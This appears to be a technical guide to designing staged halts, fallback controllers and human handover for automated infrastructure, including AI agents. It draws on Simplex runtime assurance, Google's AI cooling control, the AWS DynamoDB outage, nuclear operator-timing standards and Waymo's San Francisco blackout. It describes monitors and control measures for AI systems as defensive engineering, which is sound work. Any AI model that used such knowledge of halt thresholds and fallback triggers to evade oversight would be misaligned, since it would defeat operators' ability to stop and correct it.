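| Failures, $x_t$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Running total, $S_t$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The four failures in period 2 have no lasting effect, because the next period brings the total back to zero. From period 5 the excess adds up, and the system halts in period 8. A rule that waited for 8 failures in a single period would not have halted the system. Nine failures in one period would have halted it immediately from a total of zero, because 9 − 3 = 6.

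A lower limit is faster but less reliable. The next table gives averages for this example, assuming failures occur independently and at random.

| Limit $L$ | Average time until a false halt | Average time to catch a doubled failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 6 hours | About 33 minutes |
| 5 | Almost 3 days | About an hour |

If one real fault occurs in a month, the lower limit causes roughly 105 more false halts that month and catches the fault about half an hour sooner. Few operators would accept this if every halt were a full stop. But a staged halt can use both limits, slowing the system at 2 and pausing it for approval only at 5. A few needless slowdowns a day do little harm, and slowing the system reduces $r$, so a real fault does less damage while the total climbs to 5.

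Even with the higher limit, an operator with 100 such groups of servers would get about 35 false pauses a day. Servers also share power supplies and networks, so their failures come in clusters, which causes more false halts than the calculation suggests. KL and colleagues say that engineers who receive mostly false alarms stop investigating them, and that a check that often fires for no reason is worse than no check. At Meta, the causes of false alarms included thresholds within the range of ordinary fluctuation, groups of machines that were too small, and failures in other teams' systems.

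Over one year Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent. Every day it compared the checks' results with what happened afterwards, for example whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback. Engineers could also replay a proposed threshold against 30 days of minute-by-minute data that included known incidents. Two senior engineers reclassified 500 failures by hand and found the reported rate too low by only half a percentage point. A false-positive rate should never be the only target, because a check that never fires has no false positives. KL and colleagues make the same point, so their replay shows both the past incidents a threshold would have caught and the false alarms it would have raised.

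They also found that most teams never changed the default checks, so whoever sets a halt's default thresholds is setting them for most of the systems that will use it.

Engineers can undermine a good threshold by testing too often. At Netflix, they ran statistical tests several times during one rollout, although the tests were designed to be run only once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains that each test is another chance to mistake random variation for a fault. Testing only once doesn't solve the problem either, because an early test misses small faults and a late one lets large faults do harm until it runs.

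Their solution is a sequential test, which lets an operator check after every data point while keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout below a chosen limit. For monitoring that has no end date, the cumulative-sum test is a better fit, although some false halts are then unavoidable and the operator can only choose how often they occur.

Lindon and colleagues also warn against testing only the average. Netflix measures how long a video takes to start, and a faulty release can leave the average unchanged while more viewers have very long waits. A water company that monitored only average pressure could likewise miss a few streets with almost no pressure.

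### How often a person should review the changes

Tests can't detect some bad changes, so a person also has to review the changes at intervals. Reviewing after every few changes takes a lot of people's time, but longer intervals let more changes build on a mistake.

Suppose a review costs $C$ and takes place after every $N$ changes, so it costs $C/N$ per change. Each change is bad with probability $q$, and a bad change adds harm $h$ for every later change until the next review. On average a bad change happens halfway through the interval, so about $N/2$ changes follow it. The expected cost per change is

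$$\frac{C}{N} + \frac{qhN}{2}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows and the second rises. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{qh}}$$

Suppose costs and harm are in the same currency, with $C = 200$, $q = 0.001$ and $h = 100$. Then $N$ is about 63, and the total is about 6.3 per change. Reviewing after every 25 changes would raise the total to about 9.3 per change, and reviewing after every 250 would raise it to about 13.3.

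Few operators know how often their changes are bad, but they don't need precise figures. If the true $q$ is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long, and keeping the old one costs only 25 percent more than using the best one.

The formula gives the review interval that would justify its cost, but staff may not be able to keep up with it. At six changes a minute, 63 changes take ten and a half minutes, and a person who has to review that often will soon stop reading. The operator would have to slow the controller down or make its changes safer. If the damage calculation gives a budget below 63, such as the earlier figure of 25, the lower number should apply.

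Several assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. It assumes every review finds every bad change, but a reviewer who misses half of them leaves those in place for at least another interval. It also assumes harm grows at a constant rate. If each later change makes the mistake harder to undo, long intervals are worse than the formula suggests. Bad changes may also come in groups, for example after a software update, and the operator should then review more often for a while. It matters less if reviews take longer when there are more changes to read. If each change adds the same amount of review time, the total cost rises but the best interval stays the same.

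The formula is least reliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose a change has a small chance of immediately causing a disaster, such as contaminating a town's water. The expected harm per change is the same whether the next review comes after 10 changes or 1,000, so it doesn't affect the best interval, which stays at 63. The mathematics is correct, because a later review can't prevent harm that has already happened, but an operator could easily read the result as permission to leave such changes to the machine.

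The chance of a disaster is also very hard to estimate. After 10,000 changes without one, the chance could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 per change, by the same rule of thumb as for stages. If a disaster costs 10 million, the expected loss could be as much as 3,000 per change, nearly 500 times the 6.3 that the formula minimises. Changes that could cause a disaster therefore need approval beforehand, as permanent deletions do, and should still go to the smallest possible stage first.

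## Decide what keeps running during a halt, and how automation restarts

Once a threshold halts the automation, something else has to run the infrastructure. On a power grid, a central control system sends power stations new output targets every few seconds. If that system stops, consumption keeps changing while the targets stay the same. When consumption exceeds generation, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, equipment disconnects to prevent damage.

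In a water plant the same thing happens more slowly. Suppose the automation halts at 3 AM with the pumps delivering 100 cubic metres an hour into a tank that holds 600. Once the town wakes up and uses 250 cubic metres an hour, the tank loses 150 an hour and runs dry in four hours. With a stored volume $V$, a demand $d$ and a frozen supply $s$, the time left is

$$t = \frac{V}{d-s}$$

An operator should estimate this time for every setting the automation controls. It is the deadline for people to take over, and it determines which fallback modes are possible.

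### Four fallback modes

| Fallback mode | In the water plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last settings | Pumps keep their current speeds | Demand changes |
| Roll back | Pumps return to last week's schedule | Last week's conditions may be gone |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A float switch starts a pump when the tank is low and stops it when the tank is full | Less efficient, and someone has to maintain it |
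| Allow only protective actions | Software may stop an overheating pump but may not start one | Each action also reduces the service |

Freezing is the most predictable choice, because it prevents new changes from making things worse. It suits settings that stay correct for a long time, such as network configuration, but not a power station's output target, which can be wrong within a minute. Freezing also leaves in place any faulty change the automation has already made.

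A rollback removes the faulty change, but it needs a working saved state, which Azure Front Door lacked in October 2025. A rollback is also a large change, so it should go through stages like any other change. Microsoft's unstaged return to older software in 2012 disconnected seven clusters.

Protective actions keep equipment safe when people are slow to arrive. During a halt, software might still disconnect a damaged power line or close the valve on a burst pipe, but not make changes to improve efficiency. A long series of protective actions can shut down the whole service, so they need a limit that stops them from reducing capacity below a set minimum, like the one AWS built into its storage tool in 2017.

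During a halt, a simpler controller is usually the best choice for anything that has to respond continuously. Many power stations already have a governor, a device that measures the grid's frequency locally and raises the station's output when the frequency falls. Governors work without the central system, but they leave the frequency slightly off target until someone corrects the stations' output targets. This is typical of fallbacks, which keep the service running but slightly less well than before.

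One operator may need several of these modes at once. A data centre could freeze its network settings while handing its cooling to a simple controller.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to arrange the switch to a simpler controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to the late 1990s. It was originally meant to let engineers test complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while the system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

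The design has an advanced controller, which performs well but can't be proven safe, and a baseline controller, which is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one brings the system too close to a safety limit.

The difficult part is deciding when the system is too close to its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which are within all the limits, from recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system within the limits indefinitely. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it cannot stop in time. The decision module has to act while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for changes between checks.

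Suppose a server room has to stay below 27°C. When the baseline controller takes over, the room may warm by another 2 degrees before it starts to cool, so the room is recoverable up to 25°C. The decision module checks every five minutes, and the temperature can rise by at most 0.2 degrees a minute, or 1 degree between checks. With a limit $x_{\max}$, an overshoot $o$, a maximum rate of change $r$ and an interval $\Delta$ between checks, the switch has to happen at

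$$x_{\text{switch}} = x_{\max} - o - r\Delta = 27 - 2 - 1 = 24$$

If the module checked every minute, it could wait until 24.8°C. Frequent checks therefore give the advanced controller a wider temperature range to work in, without reducing safety.

The guarantee holds only if the figures behind it are right. If someone replaces a chiller and the overshoot grows to 4 degrees, a switch at 24°C comes too late. Many plants also have a backup that nobody has proved safe, because it consists of rules that engineers added over the years. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In its case studies, on groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, the system stayed safe even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

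An abrupt switch can itself do harm, for example by sending a pressure surge through a water main. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts it with filtering, which adjusts the advanced controller's commands gradually. But filtering can hide a failing controller, because the system looks healthy while the filter keeps correcting commands. An operator who uses a filter should count the corrections and call someone when they become frequent.

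Simplex offers less guidance on returning to normal operation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the baseline controller in the traditional design stays in control forever, and that little work had been done on switching back. Their version retrains the advanced controller after a failure and then returns control to it. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module may switch back once the system is safe and stable.

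For infrastructure, stability under the baseline controller is too weak a condition for automatically returning control to the advanced one. It is evidence that the baseline controller works, but it doesn't show that anyone has repaired the advanced controller. If the fault remains, an automatic return leads to another switch, and the two controllers could keep alternating. A staged halt should therefore let software take control away from the automation but require a person to return it.

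*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles and robots that use language models and other large AI models, but it is a research agenda and doesn't show how well this would work. The approach carries over best to systems where a few measurements describe the danger, such as a server room or a tank. An AI agent that edits cloud settings has no such measurements, and nobody can easily list the states from which its mistakes are recoverable, so the main safeguard has to be a change budget.

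### Google's AI control of data-centre cooling

Google built a similar fallback into its data centres in 2018. Two years earlier, it had introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings for staff to carry out. Staff found that this took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the system control the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

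Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chose those that would use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by data-centre staff. The software in the cloud checked each action against these limits, and then the local control system checked it against its own. The system also discarded any action if its predictions about it were too uncertain.

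If the AI system broke a limit, the controls moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Staff could leave AI mode at any time, and the cooling then ran on ordinary rules. Google also kept the AI system within a narrower range of conditions than it might have, accepting smaller energy savings.

Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12 percent better than before at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. They do not report how often the fallback took over or how well it worked, which matters more here. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that Google's earlier, advisory system saved around 40 percent of cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review for Google's savings, and cites savings of 14 to 21 percent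 from another company's production data centre in 2025. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment and gives much more detail about the fallback. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a related AI system on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The building's rule-based controller was in charge by default and accepted the AI system's settings only after an operator flipped a switch.

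Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI system broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. The system sometimes had no permitted action even when there was no danger, because some of its 59 constraints on actions and 24 constraints on later sensor readings conflicted. DeepMind and Trane could also switch the system off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI system could resume.

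The researchers alternated daily between the AI system and the rules for three months to compare them in similar weather. The rules, which were the fallback, therefore got dozens of trials in ordinary operation, whereas most backups go unused until an emergency. The researchers excluded the first two hours of data after each switch because the previous controller's actions were still having an effect. For the same reason, an operator who judges a restart by its first hour would partly be judging the fallback.

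The AI system used about 9 percent less energy than the fallback rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other, so running on the fallback took roughly 10 and 15 percent more energy than AI control. That increase is modest for a few days, so nobody has to hurry the restart. However, Trane had tuned the rules beforehand, and a neglected fallback would probably use more energy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. More recent work still puts the limits outside the part that learns. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned to imitate existing controls. A separate step then corrected its actions. This controller overheated equipment far less often than controllers that learned from penalties for overheating. *From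 Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling controller that runs inside the building it controls, within a fixed safety envelope. A cloud controller like Google's needs an on-site fallback in case the connection fails.

### Amazon's outage of 19–20 October 2025

Unlike the cooling experiments, some of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) systems that failed in October 2025 had neither a fallback ready nor a switch for returning from one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives most of the facts. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, added others in a talk that Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* reproduces as an automatic transcript, which may contain errors. Times are Pacific Daylight Time.

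DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of DynamoDB's load balancers. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, so software updates the directory without human approval. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

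Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started. That night in the Northern Virginia region, one Enactor repeatedly failed to get permission to make its changes and fell far behind. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with a much older one. Another Enactor had just applied the newest plan and was deleting very old ones. It deleted the plan that the delayed Enactor had installed, which left DynamoDB's address record empty at 11:48 PM.

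The Enactors kept running but could not repair the record. As part of every update, an Enactor copied the plan in use into a rollback record so that staff could return to it later. Because there was no longer a plan in use to copy, this step failed each time and cancelled the whole update.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM. According to Kazuya's transcript, many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. The engineers got key tools working again by 1:15 AM and manually restored the addresses by 2:25 AM. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded the empty answers they had stored.

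### The backlog after the repair

DynamoDB's own failure had lasted less than three hours, but recovery took almost 12 more. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, failed next. Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but to start new ones, EC2's management software needs a current lease on each physical server. It renews these leases every few minutes using DynamoDB, so they gradually expired during the outage.

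When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that renewal attempts expired before they could finish and went back into the queue, so the software was running at full capacity but making no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 AM they limited incoming requests and began restarting selected management servers, which emptied those servers' queues. The software had renewed all the leases by 5:28 AM.

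That moved the backlog to the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. It had hours of postponed changes to process and began falling behind at 6:21 AM, so customers could start machines that had no working connection. Delays returned to normal at 10:36 AM.

Meanwhile, load balancers had started using some of these unconnected machines. Automatic health checks found them faulty, then healthy, then faulty again, and removed or restored equipment each time. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole zone out of service and sends its traffic elsewhere. Some applications then had too little capacity. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the failover. Healthy equipment came back into service, and the connection errors stopped.

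Failover is meant to be protective, but it made this outage worse because faulty information triggered it. Operators can't assume that protective automation is safe to leave running during a halt, so someone has to be able to switch it off separately, as AWS could.

Engineers restarted cautiously, beginning to relax the limits on requests at 11:23 AM. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 PM. They turned failover on again only at 2:09 PM, after the machines it monitored had recovered. Redshift, a database service, took longer. Some of its login credentials had expired during the outage, so its automation ordered replacement machines that EC2 could not yet supply. AWS finished restoring those databases at 4:05 AM the next day. Credentials can still expire during a halt, so their expiry dates belong on the operator's list of deadlines.

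### How AWS switched the address automation back on

AWS also stopped the Planner and the Enactors in every region, finishing at 5:38 AM on 20 October, according to Kazuya's transcript. Engineers did not yet fully understand the fault, but they knew it could occur in any region. Freezing the addresses was safe because AWS plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead, so DynamoDB could run for a while without address changes.

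Sources disagree about when AWS fixed the fault and restarted the automation. InfoQ's *AWS DynamoDB outage postmortem* (2025), published in November, reports that AWS had not yet fixed the fault. That is consistent with AWS's summary, in which the company promised a fix before the automation returned. But Howard said in his talk that engineers had validated a fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October and had the automation running in every region by 28 October. His dates are probably right because they come from the team that did the work.

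The validation is worth copying. The fault depended on rare timing, and Howard thought ordinary tests might run a million times without producing it. The team instead wrote a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and had a computer search it for states that break the rules. The original design turned out to be correct, but the program had diverged from it over the years. An AI assistant helped compare the model with the program before and after the fix, but it mistook an effect of the failure for the cause, so engineers had to check its findings.

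AWS announced further changes, including a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. It is also building tests of EC2's lease recovery and plans to limit new work based on the length of the queue.

### A restart procedure

Staff first have to establish the system's true state by comparing the equipment with the records, because people will have changed things by hand during the halt. If nobody adds those changes to the description the automation follows, the automation may undo them within minutes of restarting. The state also has to be easy for people to read. AWS had named its address records with long random identifiers, which suited the software but slowed down tired engineers in the middle of the night. Staff also need evidence that the cause of the problem is gone or can no longer spread, as AWS had before it turned its address automation back on.

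Much of the backlog after a halt may be worthless. An hour-old request to lower a room's temperature should be deleted, since only the latest setting matters, but a postponed security update still has to go ahead. For the remaining requests, the number released at once matters as much as the processing speed. Suppose software can process 100 requests a minute and each one expires after ten minutes. It can finish 1,000 waiting requests in time. If 10,000 arrive together, processing them all would take 100 minutes, so nine in ten expire and join the queue again. Releasing 90 a minute avoids this and clears all 10,000 in under two hours.

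New requests keep arriving too. With a backlog $B$, a safe rate $c$ and new requests at a rate $a$, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{B}{c-a}$$

A backlog of 6,000 changes takes ten hours to clear if the system can safely make 30 changes a minute and 20 new ones arrive each minute. If the operator limits new requests to 10 a minute, it takes five hours. AWS limited incoming work for this reason, and had to choose which work to hold back. In Lambda, a service that runs short programs, it slowed background jobs first so that customers waiting for an immediate answer got one.

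The operator should then restore functions one at a time, starting with those that others depend on. Before a function makes any real change, it can run in shadow mode, where the software receives live data but only logs its decisions, and staff compare them with what the existing controller does. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes this as a stage in introducing AI control of data-centre cooling, and it is also an easy test to run at a restart. But shadow mode can't reveal the effects of actions that the software doesn't take. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on the rule-based controller's data could predict energy use well while completely ignoring their own actions.

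Real changes should therefore start with a smaller change budget. The table gives an illustrative plan for the AI agent from the earlier example, whose normal budget is 100 points.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Change budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Log the changes it would make | 0 points |
| First live stage | Restart programs | 25 points |
| Second live stage | Also change settings | 50 points |
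| Full operation | Also remove capacity | 100 points |

The first live stage allows 25 restarts at 1 point each. If the agent still mishandled one restart in 20, the chance of at least one failure in those 25 would be 72 percent, by the same formula as for rollout stages. Restarts don't test how the agent removes capacity, so each new function needs its own trial. Each stage also has to last long enough for the effects of its changes to appear, and that time varies greatly. Luo and colleagues found that a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but that changing the order in which the chillers switched on and off required predictions weeks ahead. They did not let the AI system make that decision during the experiments, and an operator can likewise withhold any function whose effects are too slow to test during a restart.

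A named person should sign off the start of the first live stage and every increase after it, but software may move the automation back a stage without approval. Restarting in stages with sign-off slows recovery, which sometimes does real harm, for instance when the fallback can't keep up with demand. In that case the operator can shorten the stages but should keep their order. Where the fallback only uses some extra energy, there is little reason to shorten them.

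### How a failed restart shows

A system can look busy even when its restart has failed. EC2's lease software was very active at 3 AM but making no progress, so a measure of activity would have falsely reassured staff. Staff need to see how many requests the system completes and how many are waiting. The restart has failed if the queue keeps growing while the operator limits new requests, or if most of the work consists of repeated attempts.

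Equipment that alternates between healthy and faulty is another bad sign. An average can hide this, because half the machines may look healthy at any moment even though none is reliable. Counting how often each machine changes state reveals the problem quickly.

Problems may also appear in a downstream system. By 5:28 AM on 20 October, customers could start virtual machines again, and a count of successful starts would have shown a recovery, but many of those machines soon had no network connection. A better check tests the whole service as a customer would use it, by starting a machine and sending data to it, or by measuring water pressure at a distant tap instead of at the pump.

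The operator should decide in advance which of these signs ends the attempt. AWS engineers did not decide to limit incoming work until 109 minutes after DynamoDB returned, partly because they had to invent the procedure as they went. A written rule could be simple, such as returning to the fallback if the queue grows for 15 straight minutes. The operator should also limit the number of attempts, as a recloser does. After a second failed restart, the automation should stay off until someone has found the cause.

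## Hand control back to people in time

A fallback mode gives people time to take over, but that time is useful only if they still know how to run the system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can erode that skill. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, so people get the hardest cases without the routine work that would have kept them in practice. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft, but the argument applies just as well to an engineer who supervises an AI agent.

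### What operators lose

Manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. A practised operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but after a long period of watching a machine may overshoot like a beginner and make the process swing around the target. If this happens while responding to a fault, the operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

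Operators lose track of the present state of the plant too. Someone controlling a process remembers its readings and also has predictions about what it will do next and plans for their own next steps. Those predictions and plans take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This is an observation of working habits rather than a measurement, and colleagues already had those plants under control. Someone called to a halted system at night will probably need longer. In the leap-day outage, Microsoft's staff found the bug 53 minutes after becoming aware of the problem. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, almost three hours passed between detection and the decision that ended it.

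Automation needs an alarm to alert people to problems, because they can't watch it closely for long. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Like the filters described earlier, a good controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it. A pump controller might slowly speed up a worn pump for weeks, so the pressure looks normal. Bainbridge advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and that they should monitor for unusual movements in what they control.

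### How the nuclear industry allows for human response

Nuclear engineers have had to measure these problems in minutes. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) gives criteria for when operators may perform a safety action and when a machine must. In the early 1980s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory described how a draft of the standard worked.

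The designer starts with the time between a fault and the moment when the plant would exceed a design limit. From this the designer subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to respond. People have whatever remains, and it has to cover two things. One is a margin in which the plan does not rely on them to act at all, so that they can get over the shock, check what the automatic systems have done and diagnose the fault. The margin is longer for severe, rare or unfamiliar events. The other is the time to carry out the actions, with at least 45 seconds for each manipulation, such as turning a switch and checking that the equipment has responded. With a margin $m$ and $n$ manipulations, and all times in minutes, people can be responsible for the action only if

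$$t_{\text{limit}} - t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{equipment}} \;\geq\; m + 0.75\,n$$

Suppose a fault will flood a pumping station in 30 minutes. The alarm sounds after 4 minutes and the valves take 6 minutes to close, which leaves staff 20 minutes. They need 6 of those to carry out eight manipulations, so they have 14 minutes to understand what is happening. The operators Bainbridge described took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a plant that was working normally. The engineer should therefore automate the closure or raise the alarm sooner.

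The 45-second figure suits a control room where every switch is within reach. If someone has to drive to the pumping station, the journey will take up most of the time needed to take control.

The standard's figures had little evidence behind them. Oak Ridge found too few records from real plants to support any time criterion, so it timed qualified operators in simulators and planned to compare the results with real events. It also doubted the draft's assumption that people diagnose a problem before acting. Interviews and plant records indicated that operators often act on symptoms before they fully understand the cause, and learn from how the plant responds. People who take over a halted system therefore need some actions that are safe to try.

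The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), raised a similar objection to the 1994 edition. Its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) notes that the committee had advised against relying on that edition because it could not review the technical basis. Infrastructure operators would do better to copy the method than the numbers. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track response times.

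The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes two plants whose plans relied too heavily on people. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, staff had to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after a leak, before a storage tank ran low. In 1996 the company changed the procedure and assumed staff would have 11.3 minutes. The version the NRC had approved involved more than ten manual actions. If the new one needed ten, at 45 seconds each, those actions alone would take seven and a half minutes.

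The NRC found that the company had no adequate evidence for the shorter time in the worst case, when a valve that should close automatically stayed open. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the timed crew trials left out the extra steps it would require. The company had also not allowed for credible mistakes, and had tested the handover only with the rest of the automation working.

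At Prairie Island, a nuclear plant in Minnesota, the company discovered that an emergency water intake might not supply enough water after an earthquake. It planned for staff to shut off less important cooling, and assumed they would have at least an hour to do it because a canal would keep supplying water. But the canal wasn't built to survive an earthquake. The NRC took enforcement action. Other infrastructure operators could make the same mistake by counting on a usually full tank or an untested backup battery to give staff time to act.

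The 1984 standard also allows people to perform a safety action only if a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements. Infrastructure needs the same rule because one mistyped command can remove too many servers, as happened in Amazon's 2017 storage outage.

### Warning people before the automation fails

An automated system that can detect when it is about to fail could alert people before the halt. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that was an early test of this. About 100 participants entered AI agents that ran a simulated power grid. The organisers tested the agents on 24 scenarios, each up to a week long and divided into five-minute steps. An opponent program disconnected a power line about once a day. A scenario ended in failure if any consumer lost power.

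An agent could raise an alarm to a human operator and name the part of the grid in danger. The organisers thought 35 minutes' warning was ideal, because the operator would need time to study the problem. An alarm counted as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. An agent lost 200 points for a failure without a valid alarm and earned 100 for completing a scenario.

To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave the operator an attention budget. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of 3. Starting from a full budget, an agent could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait about 16 hours to raise another.

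The best agent completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. In 5 of its 8 failures, it gave a valid alarm 20 to 45 minutes before the grid failed. In the other three, its best alarm came only 10 minutes before, too late to count. Marot and colleagues report that late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. In two scenarios, the two leading agents raised their last alarm at about the right moment partly by luck, because they had no budget left for another.

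Most of the alarms did not come before a failure. The best agent averaged 0.63 alarms a day and kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days, so it raised roughly 80 alarms, but only five failures had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have signalled real danger that the agent then escaped. A human operator would still have had to investigate them.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules, and the results suggest that better automation may not be easier to supervise. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when combined with an agent that did nothing to protect the grid, but in only 10 with an agent that took sophisticated corrective action. The more capable agent could often fix an overload, so many of the alarms were unnecessary and used up the budget. Its remaining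 failures also had more complicated causes.

An improved rule simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance and raised an alarm if the grid could not withstand it. This increased the valid warnings to 21 for the passive agent but only to 13 for the capable one. The idea is still useful for a staged halt because software can warn that the system would not withstand the next lightning strike, even though no alarm can predict the strike itself.

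The competition used a formula in place of a human operator, so the results don't show what real people would have done with 35 minutes. Better evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023 and studies AI assistance for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The competition's agents are also several years old, but even a much better agent would struggle to warn early of a sudden event, so the fallback has to work without early warning.

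### How many alarms one person can handle

Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse operators. ISA-18.2, a later American standard for alarm systems in process plants, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator, and about two in that time as the most a person can manage. It describes more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

These limits suit alarms that someone can deal with quickly. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, one every ten minutes fills the operator's whole shift. The competition's limit of 1.5 a day is much lower, but each of its alarms required a detailed study. For a staged halt, limiting the minutes of work that alarms create is therefore better than limiting the number of alarms.

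### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Average rates also give little information about a day when every system needs help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

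Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that traffic signals started going dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car continued by itself. Staff or others had to move the car after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by traffic as well as stops at dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

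SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times to get cars moved, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software could evidently handle most of the intersections. The paper describes the confirmation rule as a precaution from early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles interviewed by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. His assessment seems right.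 Each request for confirmation was reasonable, but Waymo had not planned for hundreds of cars to meet the same problem on the same evening.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance employees were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works well while requests are short and unrelated. But if a tenth of the 829 cars in San Francisco had asked for help at once, their 83 requests would have outnumbered the staff on duty worldwide. Outsiders can't calculate the real queue. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

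### Calculating the queue

Suppose four operators supervise many automated systems, and each request takes one operator ten minutes on average. Together they can clear 24 requests an hour. The table shows the average wait under the standard queueing model, in which requests arrive independently and at random and handling times vary widely around ten minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of operators' time in use | Average wait before someone starts |
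|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | Under 1 minute |
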